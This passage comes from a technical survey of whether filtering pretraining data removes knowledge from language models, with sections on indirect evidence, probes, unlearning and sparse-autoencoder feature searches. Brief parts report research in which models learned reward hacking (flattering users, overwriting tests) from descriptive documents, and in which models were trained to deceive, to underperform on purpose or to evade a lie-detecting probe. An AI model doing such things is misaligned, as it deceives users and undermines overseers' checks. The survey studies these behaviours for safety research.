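Influence scores are estimates, so Dai and colleagues checked them by retraining. For each construction, they deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that were not direct examples, about 2.5% of the corpus, and trained a new model from the same starting weights. They compared it with a model trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Deleting the influential sentences reduced accuracy more for every construction in all five models. Averaged over the models, the extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points,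 with a median of about 12.

For the five constructions with enough direct examples to compare, deleting 60,000 direct examples did less damage than deleting the same number of influential indirect sentences. But Dai and colleagues picked the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their influence, so the result doesn't show that models learn more from a typical indirect sentence than from a typical direct one.

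The sentences counted as indirect evidence vary in how indirect they are. One BLiMP pair requires a model to prefer "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" to the same sentence ending in "itself". One of the influential sentences for this pair, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", is a fair example of indirect evidence because it has the same kind of agreement without the intervening clause. For the pair "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches", the indirect evidence includes a sentence with the words "those products". Most people would call that a direct example of the same rule, and it only counts as indirect because the filter matches a fixed list of nouns that doesn't include "products". Dai and colleagues also did not check a sample of the sentences by hand, so some direct examples may have slipped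 through.

Shared structure explained influence better than shared words. The influential sentences overlapped in vocabulary with the test only slightly more than random sentences did. But for the 11 constructions where this could vary, they met more of the filter's structural conditions, at a median of 4.7 times the random rate. In grammar, at least, a narrow filter would keep much of the most influential text. Rathi and Radford suspected the same problem in their medical classifier.

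In Dai and colleagues' retraining experiments, deleting the indirect evidence for a grammatical construction lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, while deleting the evidence for a different construction lowered it by only 0.3. This suggests that influence scores could help a developer find and remove the text that supports an unwanted ability without doing much harm to other abilities. Whether that would work for weapons biology is a guess, since the models had only 67 million parameters and the tests covered only grammar. Checking would also take a lot of computation. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models for their experiments and used about 5,700 hours of processor time.

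The damage also depended on how well the original models had learned the construction. The largest drops were mostly in constructions they had barely learned, where their scores may have depended entirely on a few fragile associations. One exception was a construction involving "only". The original models scored 82% on it, but deleting the indirect evidence caused an extra loss of 42 points, which shows that a good test score can depend on a small part of the corpus.

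### New words and rare facts

A model has thousands of chances to learn a grammatical rule because the rule applies to thousands of words, but it can learn facts about a particular drug or pathogen only from text that mentions it.

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, studied this with invented words. They added sentences containing these words to 675,000 sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small language model on the mixture. Each invented word was a single new token, so the model couldn't get hints from its spelling. In one test, the model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Oba and colleagues varied how directly the added sentences gave the answer:

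- Direct evidence was the test sentence itself.
- Lexically indirect evidence had the same structure with other words, as in "wug is painting herself".
- Syntactically indirect evidence also had a different structure, as in "wug judges her work".

Researchers repeated each added sentence up to 100 times and tested seven kinds of grammatical knowledge. The models learned all seven from direct evidence, some faster than others. For some kinds, the models failed to learn even from lexically indirect evidence, and syntactically indirect evidence rarely helped, whereas a person who read "wug judges her work" once would probably get the test right.

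This result seems to contradict the deletion experiments because the models had different things to learn. Patil and colleagues' models already knew the words "sketch" and "appear" from many other sentences and had to extend a familiar rule to a new position. Oba and colleagues' models had to work out a property of an unknown word from a few sentences and then use it elsewhere. The second task is closer to that of a filtered model whose training data mentions a pathogen in only a few stray documents. Oba and colleagues stress that their experiments were small, with 16 million words of ordinary text, and a larger model might need fewer mentions.

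For facts about real things, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, measured how many mentions it takes for a relation to become linear inside a model. A relation here is a set of facts of one type, such as countries and their capitals or musicians and their instruments. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", it starts from a vector s for the subject, Miles Davis, at a middle layer. It ends with a vector o at the last layer, from which it predicts the object, "trumpet". The computation in between is complicated, but for some relations one linear formula approximates it well for nearly every subject:

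o ≈ W s + b

Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples, by averaging how o responds to small changes in s. Unlike a probe, this formula approximates the model's own computation. They tested it by using it to edit the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar" as his instrument. The share of such edits that work is the relation's *causality* score.

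They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. For two versions of OLMo, an open model whose training data is public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens. The more often the pairs in a relation co-occurred, the higher its causality score tended to be, with a correlation of 0.82. Counts of the subject alone or the object alone were less closely related to it. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation co-occurred often enough on average:

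| Model | Parameters | Average co-occurrences needed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

It made no difference whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. The larger models needed fewer mentions, but Merullo and colleagues conclude little from only three models.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the pairs in a medical relation co-occur 50,000 times on average, and a filter removes 98% of those passages. The remaining 1,000 would be about enough for a linear representation to form in a model like OLMo 7B. If the original count were 1,000, the same filter would leave only 20. A filter with a fixed error rate may therefore work well on obscure facts and poorly on famous ones, which helps developers if the dangerous facts are mostly obscure.

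Co-occurrence is also a loose measure, because it means only that two names appeared in the same stretch of text. Merullo and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such text usually states the fact connecting the two names. We therefore can't infer from their thresholds whether 1,000 passages that name a drug and a disease without connecting them would have the same effect.

A model can also learn a fact without forming a linear representation of it. Stars and their constellations co-occurred only about 21 times on average in OLMo 7B's data. Given five examples in the prompt, the model still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. So a poor linear relation does not prove that a filter removed the facts. The opposite also happened at one stage of training, when the relation between foods and their countries had a causality score of 65% but the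 model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Such gaps tended to close by the end of training.

Since a term's frequency in the training data has such a clear effect on the model, Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate that frequency from the finished model. They trained a predictor on one model and applied it to another, using the quality of the linear relations and the probabilities the model gave to correct answers. For GPT-J, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true frequency in 65% of cases, compared with 42% when the predictor used only the probabilities and the model's test accuracy. This could help outsiders check a filter when a developer releases a model but not its training data. However, the method isn't reliable enough to settle individual cases. It overestimated the frequency of the constellation Boötes by a factor of 346. For Princess Diana, it estimated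 5,826 mentions from a prompt about Prince William's mother and 131 from one about Prince Harry's mother, while the true figure was 27,094.

### From description to inference and behaviour

Models can also combine scattered clues into a fact that no document states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The models could then identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it, although its name was not in any training example. They could also describe a mathematical function after training only on pairs of its inputs and outputs. These inferences were unreliable, especially with smaller models and complicated patterns.

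This worries developers because a filter that checks one document at a time can't detect a fact spread over many. But Treutlein and colleagues' setup made the inference much easier. Their models had already learned about Paris and its location, and the clues all concerned one unknown and were concentrated in fine-tuning. A model trained without the relevant geography would have had nothing to connect the distances to. Filtering out a whole subject removes much of the background knowledge as well as the conclusions, which should make this sort of inference harder.

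Descriptions more directly affect how a model tends to behave. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Anthropic researchers reported training a model on documents they had generated, which claimed that Anthropic's Claude models often exploit flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly. The documents included no demonstrations of this behaviour, known as reward hacking. The model became more inclined to flatter users and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests meant to check its code. Further training of the kind developers normally give a model before release removed the most serious behaviour.

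*Alignment Pretraining* found a similar effect when documents about misbehaving AI systems were added to the pretraining data: the models misbehaved more. Neither experiment shows that a description can teach a skill. A model that overwrites a test must already know how to write code, and the documents changed only whether it used that skill to cheat.

### Which kinds of content pass from mention to ability

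Rules seem to be the easiest thing for a model to learn after direct examples have been filtered out. Many other sentences reflect the same rule, so deleting the examples leaves most of the evidence in place. The experiments on this all concern grammar and small models. Extending the result to, say, the general principles of chemistry is an inference, but it seems reasonable because a developer who removes text about chemical weapons from a corpus would keep the rest of chemistry.

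If a filter misses some documents, a model may still learn facts that are mentioned often, but it probably won't learn rare ones unless it can infer them from other facts. Models need the least direct evidence to learn dispositions, since a description can be enough to change how a model uses abilities it already has. Both results fit O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis about facts and tendencies.

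Procedures matter most for weapons biology and are the least studied. None of these experiments removed the instructions for a practical task and tested whether a model could reconstruct them from passing references. The results still seem somewhat reassuring, because a procedure requires combining many specific facts in the right order, and the models had trouble with rare facts and with links they had never been trained to make. But many steps in a procedure apply general rules, and a capable model might fill in the others by reasoning.

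Knitting would be a safe subject for an experiment. A researcher could remove all knitting patterns and instructions from a corpus, keep the novels in which characters knit, and train models of several sizes. A topic probe would almost certainly find knitting in all of them, so it would be more useful to test whether the models could correctly define a purl stitch and whether a person could knit a scarf by following their instructions.

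## Probing for answers: facts never seen, facts unlearned and facts concealed

An answer probe tests whether a model knows the facts of a subject and not just its vocabulary. Like a topic probe, it can succeed for the wrong reasons.

### Building an answer probe

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, trained their probes on pairs of examples with the same question, once with the correct answer (labelled 1) and once with a wrong answer (labelled 0). For "What is the capital of Australia?" the answers might be "Canberra" and "Sydney". They fitted a linear probe to the last token's activations at each layer. Recognising the subject doesn't help the probe tell the two examples apart, because both contain the same question.

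The wording of the answers might help the probe, though, if the made-up answers are vaguer or less plausible than the right one. A text baseline would detect this, but it wouldn't measure how much the probe gains from the model's general knowledge. For example, a model that has learned biology but no medicine can still reject a medical answer that makes no biological sense.

A probe may also detect which answer the model is about to give. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, studied models instructed to give wrong answers to questions they could answer correctly. On questions with two options, one probe found the correct answer 98.5% of the time, but it did so by detecting the model's choice and picking the other option. When Dingeto trained the probe on honest answers and tested it on dishonest ones, its accuracy fell to chance. On an honest model, a probe that detects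 the model's choice would look just as successful but would reveal nothing beyond the model's own answer.

### Facts from before and after the cutoff

Ye and colleagues used the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public. For the *seen* questions, they took passages from web pages and academic papers in the corpus and had another language model write a four-option question about each passage. They also counted how often each name appeared in the corpus by searching for exact matches, which misses paraphrases.

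The *unseen* questions concern events after 25 March 2025, the cutoff that Ye and colleagues give for OLMo 2's release. Some came from RealTime QA, a collection of news questions, and others from Wikipedia articles on current events. To guard against questions that older knowledge could answer, they asked each of the three models every question 11 times, without the answer options, and dropped any question that a model answered correctly even once. The main results use only the remaining questions, but an appendix gives results for the full set.

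The probe's score is the average probability it gives to the correct answers in the test set. A probe that had learned nothing would average about 50%. The probabilities given to wrong answers don't affect the score, so a probe that gave every answer a high probability would also score well.

| Questions | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, web | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Seen, academic | 80.2% | 76.2% | 71.3% |
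| Unseen, RealTime QA, filtered | 60.9% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| Unseen, current events, filtered | 64.3% | 59.5% | 51.1% |
| Unseen, RealTime QA, all | 41.6% | 55.7% | 51.2% |
| Unseen, current events, all | 80.8% | 82.7% | 83.0% |

Most of the apparent gap between seen facts and current events comes from the filter. On the full set of current-events questions, shown in the last row, the probe scores about as high as on seen facts, and for the largest model it scores higher. This contradicts the clear boundary that the first four rows suggest between facts that were in the training data and facts that were not.

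Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their filter favours questions the models fail. This could affect a probe's results. A probe that detected only which answer the model rates most plausible would usually be right on seen questions. It would do worse on unseen questions, even if it worked in the same way, because the filter keeps those on which the model's own answers were always wrong. Ye and colleagues add to the problem by using one of the model's own wrong replies as the wrong answer where there was one, and a random wrong option otherwise. On questions the model tends to fail, the probe therefore has to rank the correct answer above one that the model rates higher.

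A probe could find the answers to questions about events after the cutoff because some of the stories were already under way and others may be guessable. The 7B model itself chose the right option for 47.5% of the full set and the 32B model for 60.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance. Ye and colleagues also trained a small classifier called SAPLMA, which scores each of the four options from the activations and picks the one with the highest score. It was right on 67% to 75% of the current-events questions. Without a text-only baseline, we can't tell how much of this accuracy came from wording and how much from general knowledge.

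The RealTime QA questions gave the probe no such advantage, but the results for that set are strange. Removing questions that the models can answer should make the set harder, yet the 7B model got 33.9% of the filtered questions right and only 24.6% of the full set.

For an ordinary model, events after the training cutoff are about the closest thing to a perfectly filtered subject, since almost no training document could have stated the answers. If an answer probe can reach 83% on them, a similar score on medical questions would not show that a medical filter had let medical text through. Seen and unseen questions also differ in source and style. Giving the same questions to a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one removes that difference and avoids selecting questions by whether a model fails them.

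### Encoding and expressing rare facts

Ye and colleagues tested models on questions about names that appear exactly once in the training corpus. A linear probe on the 7B model scored 84%, while the model itself answered only 54% correctly. They conclude that models encode rare facts that they fail to express, and that this gap narrows as models grow.

| Model and names | Model's own accuracy | Linear probe's score | SAPLMA's accuracy |
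|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frequent | 86.5% | 82.3% | 90.8% |
| 7B, once only | 53.6% | 84.3% | 75.7% |
| 13B, frequent | 87.7% | 82.8% | 91.3% |
| 13B, once only | 60.9% | 82.2% | 77.5% |
| 32B, frequent | 92.2% | 72.3% | 93.0% |
| 32B, once only | 68.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% |

The 84% and the 54% are on different scales, because chance is about 50% for the probe and 25% for a model choosing among four options. Ye and colleagues warn against comparing them directly and compare ranks instead. Among 24 combinations of model size, name frequency and type of prompt, the one that produced these scores ranked 9th by probe score and 23rd by accuracy. But comparing ranks doesn't help much if the probe's score is only weakly related to how well the model has learned a fact. In the 32B model, the probe scored 12 points higher on names that appear once than on the most frequent ones.

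SAPLMA is a fairer comparison because it chooses among the same four options as the model. On the rare names, it beats the 7B model by 22 points, the 13B model by 17 and the 32B model by 11, which supports both the existence of the gap and its narrowing in larger models. These figures probably still overstate how much knowledge the models encode but don't express. SAPLMA was trained on labelled examples of the task, and giving the 7B model five examples in its prompt raised its accuracy from 54% to 63%. The model's accuracy is also an average over 11 replies, ten of them randomly sampled, which lowers the score when the right answer is the model's most likely reply but not a near-certain one.

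A more basic doubt is whether one mention taught the models anything. The 7B model correctly answered 53.6% of questions about names that appeared once in its training data, and 47.5% of questions about events it could not have read about. The two sets contain different kinds of question, so the 6-point difference doesn't show whether the single mention had an effect. To find out whether a single missed document matters, a developer would need to train one model with the document and one without it.

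### Models with a known history

Another way to calibrate an answer probe is to use it on models known to have had the knowledge. Dingeto did this with a method adapted from the Concealed Information Test, a forensic procedure in which a suspect sees the true detail of a crime among decoys and the examiner checks for a stronger reaction to it. The model receives a question with its options, and x_j is the activation vector at the last token of option j. On questions the model knows, Dingeto averages the difference between the correct option and the wrong ones:

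w = average of (x_correct − mean of x_wrong)

For a new question, the readout picks the option with the largest w·x_j. The subtraction happens within each question, so anything all the options share, such as the subject, cancels out.

Dingeto counted a question as known only if the model, answering honestly, got it right in every rotation of the options. The readout's accuracy on the other questions is the *unknown-item baseline*. Across eight models instructed to deceive, the readout identified the correct answer to known questions 70% to 87% of the time, against a baseline of 28% to 40%. Its accuracy on known questions was 85% for a model that Dingeto had trained to underperform, and 93% and 90% for two models that other researchers had modified to hide or suppress abilities. Wording explains little of this accuracy. For the model trained to underperform, a classifier that used only the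 text scored 30%, while a version of the readout fitted on the original model scored 82%.

The readout found much less after unlearning. RMU, one of the unlearning methods tested, trains a model so that its activations on forget-domain text move towards a random direction. NPO trains a model to make forget-domain answers less likely.

| Model | Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
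| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 85% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biology | RMU | 85% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, biology | NPO | 85% | 38% |
| Zephyr 7B, biology | RMU | 91% | 46% |
| Zephyr 7B, biology | NPO | 91% | 51% |

The baseline was 35% for both Gemma and Qwen, so in those models the readout did about as well on unlearned facts as on facts the models had never learned. Dingeto takes this as evidence that unlearning removed the knowledge, and notes that the readout can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge a model never had. So it would not distinguish an unlearned model from a filtered one. The readout also failed on a model that Dingeto trained to evade it.

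The baseline has the same selection problem as Ye and colleagues' filter, because it consists of questions the model could not answer reliably. The original model got the unlearned questions right, and some of those are probably easy to guess, so a model that had never studied the subject should beat the baseline on them. The unlearned models barely did, which suggests that unlearning also disrupted the general knowledge that makes such guesses possible. Another run also suggests broader disruption, since unlearning only cybersecurity lowered the readout from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry. These are large losses in subjects that the training did not target, although Dingeto calls the effect domain-specific.

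The direction w transfers between subjects. When fitted on hazardous-knowledge questions, it found the right answer to 81.5% of questions in MMLU, a broad academic exam. Ten questions with known answers were enough to fit a good direction. A researcher could therefore fit w on a filtered model's answers about history and geography, then apply it to medicine. Because no medical questions would be used for fitting, the readout could not learn the giveaways in them.

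### Do unlearned models keep the answers?

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* reaches the opposite conclusion, although its test material overlaps. It also tested Zephyr 7B on WMDP biology questions after RMU and NPO, and it tested other models on news articles and invented authors. Its probe generates an answer instead of choosing one. The probe starts as a copy of the model's output matrix, which turns activations into a score for every possible next token, but it reads from an intermediate layer. The researchers trained it on 80% of the questions and answers in the forget domain and tested it on the other 20%.

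These probes usually recovered more than the models' output revealed. On a news question about the year a television presenter hosted a stag party, three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while a probe on each model's activations gave the correct year, 2005. On the biology questions, RMU produced the lowest multiple-choice score of three methods, but its activations leaked more under probing than those of the other two.

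The measurements don't conflict. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* accepts that RMU looks effective under linear probes that choose among options, which is roughly what Dingeto found. RMU scrambles the activations, so a single direction may no longer pick out the right option. The generating probe is also linear, but it has a separate direction for every token in the vocabulary. For Zephyr 7B, that is about 130 million weights, compared with about four thousand in an ordinary probe. The generating probe is also trained on answers from the subject the model was meant to forget. Its size and training give it a much better chance of learning how the scrambled activations relate to the answers. On Zephyr, the one model both papers tested, even Dingeto's readout stayed well above the 25% expected from guessing, and Dingeto describes the drop after NPO as partial.

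The conclusions conflict, and neither experiment quite supports its own. Dingeto's readout could score low even if the knowledge survives in another form, and the generating probe could score high because it acquired the knowledge during its own training. The set of invented authors has 400 questions about 20 people. If the researchers split it at random, the probe trained on about 16 questions about each person before being tested on the rest, and could have learned a writer's genre or home country from them. The biology probe could have learned what a plausible answer looks like, and the language model that graded its answers gave partial credit.

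The main experiments do not include a model that never encountered the forget domain. A filtered model could serve as one. Researchers could train the same generating probe on it, and anything the probe recovered would have to come from the probe's own training, from related subjects or from text the filter missed. Only what the probe recovered from an unlearned model beyond the filtered model's level would be evidence of knowledge that unlearning had left behind.

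The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. It sets a lower limit on I(S; R), the information that the activations R carry about the content S of the correct answer, and an upper limit on I(S; Z | C), the information that the output Z adds for someone who already has the prompt C. It shows that the second quantity can be zero while the first is large. But the model computes R from C, so the activations also add nothing for someone who has the prompt. I(S; R | C) is zero for every model, including one with perfect knowledge of the subject. The proof rests on a sound idea, that an output layer can ignore a direction along which the activations still vary, but the comparison doesn't show that unlearned models retain knowledge.

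### Familiarity without an answer key

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to detect knowledge without labelling any answers. They took questions about a subject, replaced the identifying names, and subtracted the activations for each altered question from those for the original. They reasoned that the resulting vectors should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it doesn't. They averaged the vectors in groups and measured the scatter between groups on a scale from 0 to 2. In all ten models tested, the scatter was lower for 96 questions about Harry Potter than for 100 questions about invented authors, by an average of 1.20.

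The difference is very large, but knowledge may not be the only reason. The Harry Potter questions concern a single fictional world and probably repeat many of the same names. The other set has 20 questions per author, so its 100 questions must cover at least five authors. Replacing the same name repeatedly would produce similar vectors even in a model whose training data never included it. A set of questions all about one invented character would make a better comparison. Even then, the method would measure familiarity with a subject, not knowledge of a particular fact about it.

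Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal test would use a model trained from scratch on a corpus without the concept, but they considered this too expensive. Models like Rathi and Radford's come close to this, and researchers could use them to check such measures at a small scale.

### When a linear probe finds nothing

A low score can also come from a weak probe. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) used an answer probe to check whether switching off parts of a model removed its knowledge or only hid it. They fitted the probe on half of each question set, scored it once on the other half, and fitted another probe to shuffled labels as a control. With nothing switched off, the probe got 34.3% of the chemistry questions right, while the model itself got 47.8% right.

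The model chooses its answer letter through its output layer, which amounts to a linear classifier on the same activations. A linear probe that scores 47.8% must therefore exist. Vanagas and colleagues didn't find it, probably because they had only about 200 questions to train on, so they did not treat the chemistry probe's score as a measure of the model's knowledge. Likewise, if a probe can't find the answers in the unfiltered twin of a filtered model, its failure on the filtered model is not evidence about the filter's effect.

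Information can also be present in a form that no linear probe can use. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied this in a toy network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. Each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others. They first trained the network to reconstruct all the features, then trained it to stop reporting one of them, B, and tested whether probes could still detect B from the four numbers. They used a linear probe and gradient-boosted trees, a classifier that combines many small decision trees and so isn't limited to a single straight boundary. The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is chance.

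| | Linear probe | Tree-based probe | Tree-based probe, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before suppression | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| After suppression, all weights trainable | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |

Someone using only the linear probe would have concluded that B was gone. The trees still detected it until Samanta and colleagues added random noise equal to 10% of the hidden numbers' typical size before suppression. They describe the noise as a stress test, not a model of anything that occurs naturally.

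The trees may have detected B from tiny nonzero values in the toy network's four hidden numbers. Training had shrunk B's contribution to about 1% of its original length. In about 21% of inputs (0.9¹⁵), none of the other 15 features is present, so the hidden numbers are exactly zero unless B is there. A classifier could detect B in these inputs by checking for tiny nonzero values. This alone would give an AUROC of about 0.69, close to what the trees achieved, but even slight noise would make the method fail. If this is the explanation, the trees detected a real trace of B, but one that would be of little use to any later layer.

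The experiments also show that a representation can fade without any attempt to remove it. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs, B's contribution shrank just as much, because B was independent of the other features and only interfered with reconstructing them. In a control run, B was absent from the inputs, so its contribution could not change. The linear probe's score still fell from 0.867 to 0.702, while the tree-based probe's stayed at 0.927. The other features had evidently shifted, making B harder to separate with a straight boundary.

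In language, by contrast, subjects are rarely independent of the text around them. Knowing whether a passage is medical helps to predict many ordinary words nearby, so a model trained on filtered text still benefits from preserving that distinction. Knowing whether the passage concerns neurology or infectious disease probably helps less. This might partly explain why Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models kept the broad distinction but lost much of the finer one, though a toy network with 16 features can only suggest this explanation.

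## Searching sparse-autoencoder features for a filtered concept

A linear probe may find a distinction that accounts for little of the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) keeps the features that help most in reconstructing the activations, so a medical feature in a filtered model would suggest that medicine accounts for a noticeable part of the activations. But searching for such a feature takes more steps than fitting a probe and can easily miss a concept the model represents.

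### The steps of a search

The researcher first chooses a layer. Rathi and Radford labelled medical text with features from Google's Gemma 2 9B. They found that later layers tended to have better features for this task, and chose layer 31. They suspect that the difference between medicine and biology becomes clearer in later layers. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind detected harmful requests most reliably at layer 20 of the chat version of the same model. The best layer seems to depend on the concept, so a researcher who finds nothing at one layer should search others.

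The researcher then collects passages about the concept, along with control passages of similar length, style and source. She runs both sets through the model and the SAE and ranks the features by how differently they respond. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, use a simple score for this. If z_i is the activation of feature i, then

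d_i = | average z_i on concept passages − average z_i on control passages |

The score is biased towards features with large activations. A feature that averages 50 on medical passages and 45 on the controls scores 5, while a better detector that averages 2 and 0 scores 2. Dividing by each feature's typical activation corrects this. Tyagi and Heimersheim left the correction out because they kept the top 1,024 features, and earlier results suggested that it helps mainly when a researcher keeps fewer than 32. It is therefore worth including in a search for a single medical feature.

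Next, the researcher reads the passages that most activate the top features, which can reveal unintended differences between the two sets. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. With the help of SAE features, they noticed that the sets also differed in formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. They removed these differences before going on.

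Rathi and Radford found their 600 medical features by starting from written labels instead of a ranking. They kept a feature only if its description scored at least 0.9 on the automatic check, and counted it as strongly active on a token if its activation was at least four standard deviations above its average. They chose these settings mostly by inspecting the results.

Gemma was not one of the filtered models, which were much smaller. The 600 features show how much a search can find in a large model trained on plenty of medical text, but searching a small filtered model is much harder.

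The last step is to test promising features on new passages, because with thousands of features, some will fit a small set by luck. Suppose 6 of 12 passages are medical, and each of 16,000 features fires on a random 6 of the 12. Each feature would have a 1 in 924 chance of firing on exactly the medical ones, so about 17 features would do so by chance.

### What text to train the SAE on

An SAE learns from the activations a model produces on some body of text. If that text is the filtered corpus, hardly any of those activations come from medical passages. A medical feature would then do little to reduce the SAE's training loss, so the SAE may not learn one even if the model has a clear medical direction.

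*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, illustrates the problem in a small, ordinary chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. It studied the *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space that earlier work had linked to refusing requests. An SAE trained on the Pile, a general text collection, could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable features. Its most relevant feature was coarse, and steering the model with it worked less well than steering with the direction itself. An SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the direction better and had better features for steering. Both SAEs used activations from the same model, so the first SAE's failure did not mean that the model lacked the concept.

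Training SAEs on more suitable text does not always make them as good as linear probes at detecting a concept. Smith and colleagues retrained SAEs on conversations and also fine-tuned existing ones, with similar results. Fine-tuning helped the SAEs detect harmful requests but closed only about half the gap between them and an ordinary linear probe.

Adding medical text to the SAE's training data risks producing features that suggest medical knowledge the filtered model lacks. The model's activations still identify the words of its input, so the SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by giving a feature to "catheter" or to a group of tokens with similar embeddings, even though the model's later layers might barely use that information. If medical tokens were hidden by replacement during the model's training, their embeddings may also be unusual in similar ways. A single feature for unusual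 tokens would then fire on medical passages, and anyone naming it from those passages would call it medical.

One way to check whether the filtered model's feature depends on training is to train an SAE in the same way on an untrained network of the same design. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that such a network also represents different inputs differently, so its SAE could have features for medical words too. If the best of these features detects medical passages as well as the filtered model's feature does, the search has not shown that training contributed anything.

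Words with both medical and non-medical meanings, such as "virus", "culture" and "discharge", provide another check. A feature that activates equally on both uses is probably tracking the word. If it activates only on the medical use, the model must be combining the word with its context. The feature should also not activate on rare words from other subjects, such as the sailing terms proposed earlier for testing topic probes.

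Ordinary unfiltered text with some extra medical text is probably a better choice for training the SAE than medical text alone. One commenter on *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* guesses that very narrow data would worsen *feature splitting*, in which one concept breaks up into several narrower features. With few concepts to learn, the SAE could use its spare features for niche combinations of them.

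The researcher also can't simply reuse an SAE trained on the unfiltered twin. The two models were trained separately, so they may represent medicine along different directions, even if both represent it.

### Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

The amount of medical text an SAE needs to learn medical features depends partly on how many features it has. Its training loss is an average over tokens, so if a concept occurs in a fraction p of the tokens, and giving it a feature lowers the loss by g on each of them, the feature lowers the average loss by p·g. Since the number of features is fixed, training tends to assign them to the concepts with the largest p·g.

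As a rough calculation, suppose that g is the same for every concept and that a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as is roughly true of words. A dictionary of 16,000 features would then cover the 16,000 most common concepts. If a filter makes one of them 50 times rarer, its rank number becomes about 50 times larger, so the concept ranked 16,000th would now need a dictionary of about 800,000 features. Real SAEs are less regular because they often use several features for one concept, but a search of filtered text still needs a much larger dictionary or extra examples of the concept.

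Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that features in SAEs with larger dictionaries were on average less likely to fire on new text resembling the examples that defined them. One known cause is *feature absorption*. If an SAE has features for both mathematics and algebra, it can reduce its sparsity penalty by leaving the mathematics feature off whenever the algebra feature is on. Likewise, a general medical feature might miss every passage about vaccines if the SAE has a separate vaccine feature.

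Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes trained to detect spam from SAE features of Gemma 2 9B did worse with a dictionary of 262,000 features than with one of 16,000. The larger SAE also had fewer features active per token (259 against 408), so dictionary size may not be the only reason.

Rathi and Radford warn that SAEs trained on small models might lack the variety of features needed to label text in more realistic and difficult domains. Most filtered models available for research are small, so this concern applies to any search inside them.

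### SAE features compared with linear probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few features should rely less on accidental correlations than a probe that can use every direction in the activations. Smith and colleagues tested this idea on the task of detecting harmful intent in requests. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks absent from training. Some examples contained harmful-looking text inside a harmless request, such as an instruction to repeat the text in capitals.

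The ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar datasets and jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. Probes that used about 20 features fit these examples and did well on new ones of the same kind, but they did clearly worse when the datasets and jailbreaks changed.

Smith and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe also did significantly worse than the original probe on the changed data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent. They leave open why the SAE had no good feature for it. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the original probe was combining many other concepts, or the model might represent it and the SAE failed to learn it.

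Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because the SAE features had helped to find the formatting differences that could have misled the linear probes. The team still gave SAE research a lower priority afterwards, citing its own negative results and those of other groups on probing, unlearning and steering.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for a different concept, whether a question can be answered, in Gemma 2 models. Linear probes on the activations beat SAE features within each type of question, and the features transferred inconsistently to other types. According to Tyagi and Heimersheim, SAE probes improved with more features in earlier tests on more than 100 datasets, with the gains tapering off at around 512 features. A detector that needs hundreds of features is not much easier to interpret than a linear probe.

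These results come from ordinary models, but there is no obvious reason to expect SAEs to do better on filtered ones. If a topic probe succeeds on a filtered model and a feature search fails, the most likely explanation is that the search is the weaker method. Similarly, Rathi and Radford filtered their corpus with a linear probe rather than the SAE features themselves, partly because running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute and partly because SAEs are worse classifiers.

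### Unreliable labels and missed examples

Searching for features by label depends on the labels being right. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 randomly chosen features from an SAE with about 262,000 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. They compared the passages that most activated each feature with its description on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features.

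| Result of the inspection | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the passages | 155 | 77.5% |
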